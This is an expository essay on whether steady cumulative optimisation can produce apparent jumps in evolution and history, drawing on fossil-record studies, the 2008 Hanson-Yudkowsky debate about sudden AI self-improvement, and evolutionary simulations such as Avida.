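# Whether Steady, Cumulative Optimisation Can Produce Apparent Jumps in Evolution and History

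## What "steady optimisation" and "apparent jump" mean

Evolutionary and human history both contain changes that look sudden on a long timeline. The human and chimpanzee lineages split some six or seven million years ago. If a seven-metre line stands for seven million years, most of the growth of the human brain falls in the last two metres, farming begins about 12 millimetres from the end, and industry takes up the final quarter of a millimetre. Yet the processes behind these changes seem to work gradually. Natural selection favours slightly better variants over many generations, and people improve tools, crops and machines mostly by adjusting what they already have.

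In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), the artificial-intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a search running at a constant rate can still produce what looks like a jump, because one improvement makes the next easier to reach. The search may instead have sped up, something outside it may have changed, or the record may make a slow change look quick. Telling these explanations apart requires definitions, because "steady", "gradual" and "sudden" each have more than one meaning.

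### Effort, yield and result

An optimisation process is anything that produces variants and keeps the better ones. Its search effort is how many variants it tries per unit of time and how strongly it keeps the better ones. A home baker who tries two changes to a bread recipe every weekend, and keeps whichever loaf the family prefers, applies a constant search effort. In natural selection, the number of variants depends mainly on population size, mutation rate and generation length, and the strength of selection depends on how many more offspring the better-adapted individuals leave. In invention, the equivalents are how many people try new things and how readily others copy what works.

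Yield is the improvement gained per unit of search effort. The baker's first few weekends may transform the bread and the next twenty barely change it, with the same two experiments each time. The two quantities multiply:

rate of improvement = search effort × yield

Suppose a population tries 100 variants a century, and each improves a trait by an average of 0.01 units. The trait gains one unit a century, or 50 units in 5,000 years. Now suppose the average gain per variant rises to 0.2 units. Over the next 500 years the trait gains 100 units, twice as much as in the previous 5,000, even though the population still tries 100 variants a century.

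"Steady" can therefore describe the effort, the yield or the resulting trait. "Steady optimisation" means steady effort, so showing that a trait changed unevenly does not show whether the effort behind it was steady.

Because yield is improvement divided by effort, anyone who has measured only the improvement can assume constant effort and attribute the whole jump to yield. The claim that effort was steady can therefore be tested only where effort can be measured separately. Experimenters can do this because they control population size, but palaeontologists and archaeologists mostly have to infer effort.

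### What can change the pace

Yield can rise through a cascade, a chain of different improvements in which each makes the next possible or easier to find. Suppose the baker lets the dough rise overnight. The long rise replaces much of the kneading, so the baker can handle a much wetter dough, which gives off enough steam to make a lidded pot worth trying. The baker never runs more than two experiments a weekend, but makes three large improvements in one spring.

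With feedback, an improvement increases the search effort, so optimisation is no longer steady. For example, if the bread becomes good enough to sell, the baker can buy a second oven with the takings and run four experiments in a weekend. The nearest term in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is "cycle", a repeatable transformation whose output becomes its own input.

An outside trigger is a change that the process did not produce. For example, the loaves improve at once when a local mill starts selling stronger flour.

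Real cases can be hard to classify as either cascade or feedback. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) describes selective problems that keep growing because a lineage's response to one problem helps create the next. A growing problem might strengthen selection, which would count as more effort, or it might only open up new solutions, which would count as higher yield.

### How a record comes to show a jump

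A jump in a record can have at least six sources:

- Gaps in the evidence. Change continues while nothing preserves it, and the next fossil or document differs sharply from the last.
- Coarse dating. Researchers with only a few dated points often spread the time between them evenly, which makes change in a slowly formed layer look fast.
- A measure that registers change only past a threshold. A river may rise all week, but a count of flooded houses stays at zero until the water tops the bank.
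- A change in yield, as in a cascade.
- A rise in effort, through feedback or for some other reason.
- An outside trigger, such as a shift of climate that alters which variants do well.

Gaps in the record, coarse dating and thresholds can each make a process appear to jump when it didn't. The neutral term "apparent discontinuity" means a change that looks like a jump at a given time resolution and on a given measure, whether or not the process itself jumped.

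How much gaps in the rock distort the record of evolution depends more on their length than on the total time missing. Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, simulated traits evolving over two million years or more, and the build-up of the limestone that would hold the fossils, under two histories of sea level. Traits that evolved in a consistent direction appeared to jump wherever a long fall in sea level had left a long gap in the rock. Traits that fluctuated around a fixed value looked the same with or without gaps. Two simulated sites preserved the same share of elapsed time to within 2 per cent, but the site with a few long gaps distorted the history far more than the site with many short ones. Statistical tests were more reliable than visual inspection, and usually still identified the directional traits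 as directional.

Redating has made at least one well-known burst of evolution look gradual. Malmgren, Berggren and Lohmann (1983), in *Evidence for punctuated gradualism in the Late Neogene Globorotalia tumida lineage*, measured the shells of a single-celled plankton species and its ancestor in a sediment core from the Indian Ocean. The shells hardly changed from 10.4 to 5.6 million years ago, took on a new shape over the next 600,000 years, and then hardly changed again up to the present. These dates were based on the assumption that sediment had built up at an even rate from the Late Miocene to the Late Pliocene, a period that includes the burst. MacLeod (1991), in *Punctuated anagenesis and the importance of stratigraphy to paleobiology*, redated the core using the first and last appearances of 41 other kinds of plankton. He found that sediment had built up at 1.88 centimetres per thousand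 years in the part of the core that holds the burst, and at 3.97 in the part above it. A metre of core therefore represents about 53,000 years in the slower part and 25,000 in the faster part, so assuming an even rate makes change in the slower part look about twice as fast relative to change in the faster part. On the new dates the burst stood out less, and Hohmann and colleagues count the change as gradual.

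### Stasis, random walk and directional change

Deciding whether a series of measurements contains a jump requires some idea of what the series would look like without one. Palaeontologists compare a series with three basic patterns. In stasis, the trait fluctuates around a fixed value. In a random walk, each step starts where the last one ended and has no preferred direction. Directional change is a random walk whose steps tend to go in one direction.

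In both walks, the expected change after time *t* is μ*t* and the typical scatter around it is σ√*t*, where μ measures the bias (zero in an unbiased walk) and σ the size of the random component. Because the expected change grows with *t* and the scatter only with its square root, a biased walk's expected change exceeds the scatter once *t* exceeds (σ/μ)². In their directional simulations, Hohmann and colleagues set μ at 5 and σ at 1 per million years, which puts the crossover at 40,000 years. The trait would move backwards about three times in ten between samples 10,000 years apart, but almost never between samples a million years apart. Ben-Dor and Barkai make the same point about weak but persistent pressures, whose effects look like noise in closely spaced samples and like a trend in widely spaced ones.

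Sustained trends are rare in the fossil record. In *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis* (2007), the palaeontologist Gene Hunt fitted those three patterns to 251 series of trait measurements from 53 fossil lineages. Directional change fitted best in only 5 per cent of the series, and the rest divided almost evenly between random walks and stasis. More sensitive methods later raised the share for directional change to 13 per cent. Uneven histories are therefore normal for fossil traits, so finding one is weak evidence for a cascade.

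Selection can stay strong for a very long time without moving a trait in any particular direction, so a flat stretch does not mean that selection had stopped. Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard (2015), in *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis*, simulated traits that kept adapting to a changing climate, and the results reproduced important features of the fossil series, including how often stasis occurs.

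A random walk can also produce a fast stretch by chance. In *Gradual or pulsed evolution* (2008), Hunt treats a punctuated explanation as a stronger claim, that the rules governing change shifted for a while. That is hard to establish from a handful of fossils. Ergon (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* that the standard fitting method can overestimate or underestimate directional change when data are sparse and measurement errors are realistic.

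### Gradualism and punctuated equilibrium

Charles Darwin expected evolution to leave long series of intermediate forms, and attributed their rarity to gaps in the geological record. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that palaeontologists had turned this expectation into a doctrine, phyletic gradualism, which no fossil could disprove because any break in a series could be attributed to missing rock. Eldredge and Gould instead proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for most of their existence and that most change happens in short episodes when species split. They took the mechanism from the study of living animals, in which a small population at the edge of a species' range becomes isolated, adapts to local conditions, and may later spread back.

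| | Phyletic gradualism | Punctuated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of a new species | An ancestral population turns into it | A lineage splits |
| Pace | Slow and even | Rapid |
| Who changes | Usually the whole ancestral population | A small part of it |
| Where | All or much of the ancestral range | A small, isolated area at the edge |
| What the rock should hold | A long series of graded intermediates | A sharp break where the new species moved in |

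The Jurassic oyster *Gryphaea* was a textbook example of gradualism because its shell supposedly coiled more and more tightly in successively younger rocks. Later work found that *Gryphaea* appeared abruptly and then showed no progressive change, which suggested that it had evolved elsewhere and migrated in. Eldredge and Gould took this as support for punctuated equilibrium, but conceded that fossil data alone could not decide between it and gradualism.

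Critics, including Richard Dawkins, replied that hardly anyone had ever believed in evolution at a constant speed. Darwin wrote in 1866 that the periods in which species changed had probably been short compared with those in which they stayed the same. The dispute arises partly because "gradual" is ambiguous. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)*, a guide on a Brandeis University website, gives the word two senses: change by small steps, and change at a slow, even speed. Punctuated equilibrium conflicts only with the second.

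Its claim about stasis has partly held up. Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, object that recent surveys define stasis too narrowly. They argue that the original definition required only that the oldest and youngest members of a species be statistically indistinguishable, so a random walk that ends near its starting point should count. That is a fair reading of the 1972 theory, and it would considerably raise the share of cases counted as stasis. The claim that change clusters when species split has been tested much less.

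Punctuated equilibrium does not assume steady search effort. A small isolated population produces fewer variants than a large one, and new local conditions may strengthen selection, so both parts of search effort can change at the same time as the trait. The theory is also about species, so applying it to farming or industry is only an analogy. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, complains that the name has become a blanket term for sudden change in any system, even education policy.

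"Sudden" has a special meaning in geology. Malmgren and colleagues cite a rule that a punctuation must take less than 1 per cent of the new species' duration, which is up to 50,000 years for a species that lasts five million. Other writers are looser, and *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces*, a 2018 paper on molecular evolution, allows a few hundred thousand years. Suppose that a bone lengthens by a fifth over 50,000 years in an animal that breeds at the age of ten. The average change is about 0.004 per cent a generation, which is far too small for an observer to notice, but the change would still appear as a break in most rock sequences.

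### Three questions for every case

Whether steady effort can explain a particular jump depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Is the jump real at finer resolution? Better dates, more samples or a measure without a threshold may dissolve it, as the new dates did for the plankton shells. If so, there is nothing left for a cascade to explain.

2. Was search effort steady? This needs evidence from outside the trait itself, such as population size, mutation rate and strength of selection, or in human history the number of people experimenting and how well they could pass on the results. Effort that rose because of earlier improvements points to feedback.

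3. Did one step open the way to the next? Order in time is not enough, because a change of climate could have caused both steps. It is better to remove the earlier step and see whether the later one still occurs, or to run a replay experiment, in which biologists restart evolution from a stored earlier population and check whether the same outcome recurs. Nobody can replay the origin of farming, and the nearest substitute is to compare regions that took it up independently.

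## The argument that one improvement leads to another, and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky made his argument in November 2008, during a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether artificial intelligence might improve itself very suddenly. Both men used the distant past as evidence but interpreted it differently. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and some of the comments they left on each other's posts.

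### The two chains

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* starts from the puzzle that humans have a whole set of mental abilities that chimpanzees lack, although chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our genetic material, by Yudkowsky's figure. No other primate has even a few of these abilities.

Yudkowsky guessed that in the human line one improvement had led to another. Our ancestors could already guess what others were thinking, roughly as well as chimpanzees can. Getting better at this helped them model themselves, which supported recursion (thoughts nested inside other thoughts), which made language possible. Language gave rise to politics, politics rewarded individuals who could outwit the rest, and wit then became attractive to mates. He ended the list with "or something" because fossils rarely show the order of events. His main point was that a series of improvements, rather than any single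 one, separated humans from chimpanzees, and that this series never began in chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky's other chain runs from farming to writing. Farmers stay in one place and repeat the same work every year, so they trade regularly, run up debts and need records of them. Surpluses and cities also allow some people to specialise. He doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing. He gave more weight to specialisation, because one person who spends a lifetime on a subject may get further than a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about it.

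These chains were his examples of a steady search producing an apparent jump. He argued that natural selection worked at the same rate throughout human evolution, but came upon one easy and valuable improvement, which put another within reach, and so on. In his words, "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs". In a post from June 2008 he had compared the process to a jumper, whose legs never get stronger, crossing an archipelago in which good islands tend to lie next to better ones.

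Neither chain clearly involved steady effort. If politics rewarded outwitting others, one link in the human chain strengthened selection, making the process feedback as well as a cascade. Yudkowsky came to accept something like this. In December 2008 he wrote that selection on brain-related genes had been stronger in the human line, though nowhere near a thousand times stronger. In *New report*, a 2013 post introducing his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he described selection pressures as "probably increasing" over hominin history. In the other chain, farming multiplied the number of people who could try things, and full-time specialists added more trials. Both accounts may be right about what led to what, but rising effort may also explain part of the pace.

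Yudkowsky also thought it very difficult to predict which improvements will cascade. He conceded that he had a sample of one for the origin of human intelligence.

### Cycles, insight and recursion

Cascades are one of five sources of discontinuity on Yudkowsky's list. The last, which he called magic, covers advances that nobody beforehand could have imagined. The other four differ in what repeats and in what changes:

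| | What happens | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | One improvement opens the way to a different one | Farming, then debt records, then writing | The yield of the next search |
| Cycle | The same transformation repeats, and its output becomes its input | Neutrons split atoms, which release neutrons | The amount of whatever is circulating |
| Insight | One piece of knowledge makes many problems cheaper to solve | Newton's calculus | Yield, over a wide range of problems |
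| Recursion | An improvement alters the process that makes improvements | Sexual reproduction, which altered how natural selection works | The search itself |

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how a regular cycle can produce a jump. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team drew the control rods out of a pile of uranium and graphite. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. While *k* stayed below 1, each withdrawal of the last rod raised the radiation to a new level, where it settled, as Fermi had predicted. In the afternoon the team drew the rod out another twelve inches, which brought *k* to 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

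After *n* rounds of splitting, the starting number of neutrons is multiplied by *k* to the power *n*. Over 10,000 rounds, 1,000 neutrons become about 403,000 at a *k* of 1.0006. With a *k* only 0.0012 lower, at 0.9994, they would have become two or three.

Fermi could calculate the threshold because every round was the same. The steps of a cascade all differ, so there is no single multiplication factor to measure. Yudkowsky made the same point about scientific discoveries, which have no common unit, so no one can count how many it takes to produce another.

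Insight, in his sense, is mostly human. The closest thing he found in evolution was the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. When it evolved, it could already make far more kinds of protein than cells were using. He thought evolution more often takes whatever improvement is nearest. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to numbers, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually these special cases cover nearly everything the creatures meet, and learning to add in general no longer brings any advantage. A chain of easy steps can therefore lead away from a better solution.

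Recursive improvement need not grow without limit either. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and it uses the time saved to look for further savings. If each round of gains is a fifth the size of the last, the total gain rises from 20 per cent to 24, then to 24.8, and never passes 25.

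### Ten improvements at a constant rate of search

Numbers make the cascade argument easier to judge. Suppose a population tries a steady 1,000 variants a year, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a certain improvement. The improvement then takes 100,000 years to appear, on average. It makes nine more possible, one after another, each with a 1 in a million chance per variant, so each of those takes about 1,000 years.

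The expected time for all ten is 109,000 years, of which the last nine take 9,000. Nine tenths of the improvements fall in about 8 per cent of the time, and the population never tries more than 1,000 variants a year. More generally, if the first step takes *r* times as long as each later one, then

share of the expected time taken by the last nine steps = 9 / (*r* + 9)

This is 90 per cent when all the steps are equally hard, 47 per cent when the first is ten times harder than the others, 8 per cent when it is a hundred times harder, and under 1 per cent when it is a thousand times harder.

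The first improvement has about a one in ten chance of arriving within 10,000 years, and about a one in seven chance of taking more than 200,000. The burst that follows is more predictable, lasting between about 4,700 and 14,400 years nine times out of ten. In a record with one fossil every 50,000 years, all nine later improvements would usually fall between the same two fossils.

If the ten steps were instead equally hard and took 10,900 years each on average, the expected total would be the same. The longest of the ten waits would average about 32,000 years and the shortest about 1,100, so the record would still contain quiet stretches and small clusters. But the last nine steps would take 98,000 years on average, and the chance of all nine arriving within 9,000 years would be about one in four million.

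The argument works only if the search space contains a hard step followed by a run of much easier ones that can't be reached without it. If the nine easy improvements had been available from the start, the population would have found all of them within about 2,800 years, long before the hard one, and the burst would have come at the beginning.

A gradual rise in yield isn't enough to produce a jump. If each step took 20 per cent less time than the one before, the last five of the ten would still take a quarter of the total time, which would look like acceleration rather than a jump. Yudkowsky allowed for this milder case too, since a creature with more genes, or a society with more knowledge, has more things it can improve.

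The dates would not show whether effort had been steady, because the record would be the same if a population faced ten equally hard steps but tried a hundred times as many variants after the first step.

### Hanson's case for tested ideas

Hanson agreed that innovations make other innovations easier. He had opened the debate by describing loops in which one type of tool helps to improve a second, the second a third, and the third the first. When such loops are short and strong, the tools improve together quickly. But he wrote that these bursts usually run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. If such loops are common and lasting jumps are very rare, pointing to a loop does little to explain a jump unless one also explains why that burst of improvement lasted.

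Hanson's example of a chain of improvements that did not lead to a takeover was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that making useful tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse does not design better mice, so people still had to do most of the work of improving the tools.

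The two also disagreed about whether improvements normally become harder to find as a search goes on. Hanson thought returns diminish largely because the easiest gains are taken first, whereas the worked example depends on gains becoming easier, at least for a while. Yudkowsky answered that the growth of the human brain showed no sign of diminishing returns, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and did not take a thousand times as much selection. Hanson thought a single ratio of brain sizes was far from enough to show this, and he seems right, because the ratio does not measure how much selection each increase required.

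Hanson's broader complaint was that people should test new abstractions where cases are plentiful before relying on them where cases are few. Anyone who believes they have explained Einstein's great leaps, for instance, should check the explanation on ordinary flashes of insight. He used the word "abstraction" for any description that keeps some details and ignores others, and he thought an abstraction was good or bad only for a particular purpose. A description of a hammer's length and head weight helps in working out how hard it hits, but not in judging it as a wall ornament, which requires its colour and texture. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, his reply to Yudkowsky's June post, Hanson contrasted long-vetted social science with what he called a new and untested theory.

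Yudkowsky asked which abstractions, tested before human intelligence existed, would have allowed anyone to foresee it. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. His rule protects against invented explanations, but someone following it could miss an event that really is new.

### Growth rates against chains of improvement

Hanson preferred to describe past transitions using things he could measure, such as population, resource use and their growth rates. He could then say when growth sped up without first deciding which invention was responsible. Farming interested him because he estimated that growth rose about a hundredfold around that time, and he used "farming" to mean whatever had caused the rise. He thought writing was part of the cascade of changes but implausible as the main cause, and he found specialisation only slightly more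 plausible.

Hanson also tried to derive predictions from Yudkowsky's June post, which said that history enters a new epoch when an innovation such as sex or science changes the process of optimisation itself. Hanson reasoned that, if so, the largest increases in growth should coincide with the beginnings of natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 600 million years ago. Perhaps two of the five fitted the second group and none fitted the first. The growth jumps that came with humans, farming and industry also looked similar in size, whereas he read Yudkowsky as predicting that the first would be by far the largest. Hanson admitted that the fossil record was too poor for a strong test.

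Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to rank innovations this way. He said an ordinary improvement could have enormous effects if it opened a large new region to search, as cell specialisation did for animals. The correction is fair and brings his view closer to the cascade argument, but it also makes the view harder to test, because any kind of innovation may now be followed by a burst of any size.

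He had a better objection to growth rates as a measure. A wolf might use 10 per cent more energy a day and hunt 20 per cent better. Its descendants may replace the older wolves, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land will support fewer wolves even though they hunt better. Improved weapons might have had a similar effect in human history. Population growth therefore doesn't measure how fast designs improve, and a smooth growth curve could conceal a cascade.

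Later in the debate Yudkowsky argued that historical data usually fit more than one abstraction. His example was a theory of economic growth in which people make new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. Ten ideas allow 120 combinations and a hundred allow 161,700, so people soon have far more possibilities than they can explore. The theory may fit the record, he wrote, but so would any other theory in which ideas outnumber the people who could exploit them. The same criticism applies to his cascades, since a rise in effort or an outside trigger could explain a sudden change equally well.

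Hanson replied that he had never asked for proof, only for researchers to check an abstraction against data and rival abstractions before anyone relied on it. By that standard, growth rates were the better-tested abstraction in 2008, simply because people had measured some.

### The missing numbers

Fermi had calculated in advance that the reactor pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Readers of the original post noticed the contrast with Yudkowsky's use of the example. One of them, Chris Hibbert, objected that Yudkowsky had produced no mathematical or physical model for putting numbers on his predictions. The reactor story made a sudden change plausible, but Hanson already granted that one was possible, so the story gave him no reason to change his estimate of how likely it was.

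An anonymous commenter had already offered a defence, writing that Hanson's approach did give numbers but that nobody had shown why they should be correct, since they depended on a regularity among a few very different events. The commenter argued that powerful ideas tend to lead to more powerful ones, and that one could reasonably expect an explosion of ideas at some point without being able to date it. Another reader, Michael Vassar, doubted the population estimates, pointing out that experts did not agree even roughly on how many people lived in the Americas in 1491. Hanson claimed that growth theory was at least as constrained by evidence as Yudkowsky's theories, not that it was as precise as nuclear physics. Hibbert accepted this claim.

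Yudkowsky himself replied the following week that a real path of improvement would contain so many jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls that no mathematics could forecast its course, so he would make only qualitative predictions. This is a sound reason for not giving dates, but it does not answer Hibbert's objection, because even a qualitative prediction needs some grounds for thinking one outcome more likely than another.

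The same gap appears in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue Yudkowsky had posted shortly before. Two observers who have never seen an intelligence argue about what the first humans might achieve, and the sceptic asks why chimpanzees, with 95 per cent of the same genes, would not do 95 per cent as well. The believer offers several possible reasons. Learning in childhood may build on itself like compound interest. Thought may have a critical threshold, so that a single missing part is decisive. Or humans may have started down a steep genetic slope of many changes in sequence, which chimpanzees had not yet reached. Only the last is clearly a cascade, and the dialogue gives no way to choose between them. One reader called it a brilliant parable about possibility that had no bearing on probability, and Yudkowsky agreed that the analogy proved nothing.

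He did propose one relationship that he said biologists could test in a laboratory. He guessed that the pace of improvement rises with the logarithm of population size until the population is large enough to produce every possible mutation in each generation. Going from a thousand individuals to a million would then only double the pace. He had not worked through the mathematics.

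## Computer-simulated evolution with fixed rates

In a computer simulation of evolution, the experimenter chooses the population size, mutation rate and selection rule, and can keep them fixed for the whole run. This makes simulation the cleanest test of whether Yudkowsky's argument could work. It can't show how often the argument works in nature, because the experimenter also chooses the fitness landscape, the rule that assigns a fitness to every possible variant.

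### Three jumps in a string of 30 bits

*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) describes a very small example. Each individual is a string of 30 bits (ones and zeros) in three blocks of ten. A string's fitness is the number of blocks with all ten bits correct, so a block with nine correct bits adds nothing. The run began with 250 random strings. In every generation, the program drew 250 parents, choosing each string with a probability proportional to its fitness, and copied them with a 0.005 probability that each bit would flip.

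The best fitness stayed at 0 until about generation 20, when a string with one complete block appeared. It then stayed at 1 until about generation 60 and at 2 until about generation 170, when the only string with all three blocks complete appeared. The program flipped about 37 bits per generation throughout.

| Best fitness | Strings with that fitness | Generation first reached | Expected average fitness |
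|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1.07 billion | Start | 0 |
| 1 | About 3.14 million | 20 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 3,069 | 60 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 170 | 2.58 |

Average fitness stays below the best fitness, *f*, because some copies damage a finished block. It settles at about *f*(1 − μ)^*L*, where μ is the mutation probability and *L* is the number of bits in finished blocks.

The flat stretches come from drift among variants of equal fitness. In a string with one finished block, most of the other 20 bits can change without affecting fitness, and the drift continues until one copy completes a second block. That string leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals, and about one copy in 20 damages the new block, so its share of the population initially grows about 1.9-fold per generation. At that rate, its descendants make up half the population after about nine generations. In the actual run, the population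 settled at its new level within about ten.

The bits in the simulated genes change continually, even during generations in which fitness does not change at all.

The example shows that steady effort can produce jumps, but these jumps are not a cascade, because the population can complete the blocks in any order and finishing one doesn't help with the next. If anything, finishing a block slows progress, since three blocks are available at the start, then two, then one. The waits in this run were about 20, 40 and 110 generations. In a related design called the Royal Staircase, the blocks count only if they are completed in a fixed order, so each step makes the next one possible. But the blocks are all the same size, so later steps are no easier than the first, and no burst should follow.

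The jumps also depend on the population being small compared with the number of possible strings. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen found that when individuals outnumber possible strings, which here requires a population of over a billion, average fitness rises smoothly to its limit in a few generations. The best string is already present at the start and only has to multiply.

### Stuck on a peak or drifting on a plateau

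An older explanation of such pauses goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright, who pictured fitness as height on a landscape. A population climbs the nearest hill and stays there, because every route to a higher hill leads down through a valley first. Newman, Cohen and Kipnis (1985), in *Neo-darwinian evolution implies punctuated equilibria*, expressed this as an equation for the population's average value of a trait, *x*:

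d*x* = *F*′(*x*) d*t* + *a* d*W*

*F* is the landscape, so the first term pushes the population uphill. The second term adds random variation of strength *a*. Both *F* and *a* stay fixed over time, yet the population spends very long periods near one peak and then crosses quickly to another. Gavrilets (2000) notes in *Waiting time to (and duration of) parapatric speciation* that such crossings are feasible only where the valley between the peaks is shallow.

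In Gavrilets's model of a population splitting off from its ancestors while immigrants keep arriving, constant rates of mutation and migration can produce an apparent jump. With one set of rates, a new species takes about 13.5 billion generations to appear, but the successful split itself takes only about 1,200. If the new genes also help the population cope with local conditions, even fairly weak selection can shorten the wait about 50,000-fold. Gavrilets therefore expected environmental changes to trigger most splits of this kind.

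*Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) identified a weakness in the 1985 approach. That approach treats the population as a single object that must cross the valley whole, so the predicted wait grows exponentially with population size. If the valley multiplies the wait by 1,000 for 100 individuals, it multiplies it by a million for 200. In a real population, one line of mutants can cross while the rest stay on the peak. When van Nimwegen and Crutchfield modelled the process this way, the wait depended mainly on the valley's width, measured as the number of mutations needed to cross it, and much less on its depth. Escape along a level path was orders of magnitude faster, so a population with both routes available will usually take the level one.

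A small difference in the number of mutations that must occur together can decide whether a population evolves in jumps. In Wilke's *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* (2001), 10,000 strings evolved with a 1 per cent chance of error per bit. All surviving strings were equally fit, but some regions of the landscape contained fewer lethal mutations than others. To enter a better region, a string had to change several particular bits in a single copying, because strings with only some of the changes died. The population moved from region to region in distinct jumps when three bits had to change, but went straight to the best region when only two did.

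Population size and mutation rate were the same in both runs. The results differed because, ignoring copies that die for other reasons, a given triple change appears among 10,000 copies about once in a hundred generations, while a given double change appears about once every generation.

### Jumps in large populations

Drift matters less in large populations, so it can't explain every jump. Hillis (1988), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Due to Epistasis in Simulated Populations*, simulated sexual reproduction under steady selection. Sudden transitions occurred in populations of about a million, and even on landscapes with only one peak. In one run, 65,536 individuals evolved three useful traits, which depended on five, six and seven genes.

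Hillis traced the transitions to genes that are beneficial only in combination. Suppose a trait needs six gene variants, and each occurs independently in a share *p* of individuals. An individual with one variant has a *p*⁵ chance of having the other five. This is 1 in 100,000 when *p* is 10 per cent, 1 in 32 when it is 50 per cent, and about 3 in 5 when it is 90 per cent. Selection on each variant is very weak at first, but it strengthens as the others spread, and the trait then spreads rapidly through the population.

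Hillis called this positive feedback. The population and the fitness rule stay the same, but selection on each variant grows stronger, so the case lies between a rise in yield and a rise in effort. The variants help one another, unlike the blocks in the 30-bit example, but together they form a single trait rather than a series of different improvements. Hillis also found that, even in simulations, a large group of genes rarely had to be complete before it brought any benefit. Partial benefits make the transition less abrupt.

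### Folding RNA

RNA gives a less arbitrary landscape, because physics determines which variants are equivalent. An RNA molecule is a chain of chemical units, or letters, of four kinds. The chain folds back on itself, and many sequences fold into the same shape. A simulation from 1998 began with 1,000 identical molecules of 76 letters each and copied them with an error rate of one letter in a thousand. Molecules multiplied faster the closer their shape was to a target, the cloverleaf of a transfer RNA.

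The population reached the target after about 11 million replications, along a path of 43 shapes. Progress was quick during a short early phase, then came in sudden steps between long flat periods. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (2019) describes the same cycle in several RNA simulations. Mutations that leave the shape unchanged accumulate and the sequences grow more varied, until one produces a better shape and its descendants replace the rest.

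Some changes of shape were easy, such as lengthening or shortening a paired stretch by one pair, which a single mutation could do in most sequences. Others were hard, such as sliding one strand of a paired stretch several places along the other. A single mutation could do this only if the rest of the sequence already had suitable letters, and the population could reach such sequences only by drift. Most of the sudden gains coincided with hard changes. A hard change could also set off a run of easy ones, which is the pattern the cascade argument requires.

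Effort was not quite steady in this simulation, however. Fitter molecules copied themselves faster, so the number of copyings per unit of time rose from about 4,300 on some early plateaus to about 10,800 on some later ones. This is feedback, even though the error rate and the capacity of the simulated vessel never changed. The early and later plateaus lasted about equally long, so the later ones took about two and a half times as many copyings, a fall in yield that the faster copying hid.

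*Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation* (2024) adds that new shapes may arise in bursts. This would make progress more uneven, but a constant average rate of new variants is enough to produce a long pause followed by a jump when a rare shape appears and spreads.

### Digital organisms that learned to compare

The strongest evidence that one step made another possible comes from Avida, software in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could copy themselves but do nothing else. Each copied instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another, and each copied program had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and the same chance of losing one.

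A program that performed a logical operation on numbers from its environment received extra running time, which let it copy itself faster. Nine operations earned a reward, which ranged from a doubling of speed for the two simplest to a 32-fold increase for the hardest, EQU. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they match. Only one of the 26 available instructions performs logic, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, coordinated with many other instructions.

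Lenski and colleagues rewarded simpler operations as well as EQU in 50 populations, and EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50, they rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. The number of variants tried can't explain the difference, because the second group tested more, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million. Its programs were shorter and reproduced faster. The experiment was meant to vary selection, which had no simpler operations to preserve in the second group.

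Lenski and colleagues also traced the line of descent in one population mutation by mutation. EQU first appeared at the 111th mutational step, in a program of 60 instructions, 35 of which were needed for EQU. Twenty-two of those 35 were also used for simpler operations. The last mutation brought the 32-fold reward but removed a simpler operation worth fourfold. The mutation before it had cut fitness by more than half by destroying another simple operation. EQU disappeared when the experimenters reversed that earlier mutation, so the improvement depended on a change that was harmful when it occurred.

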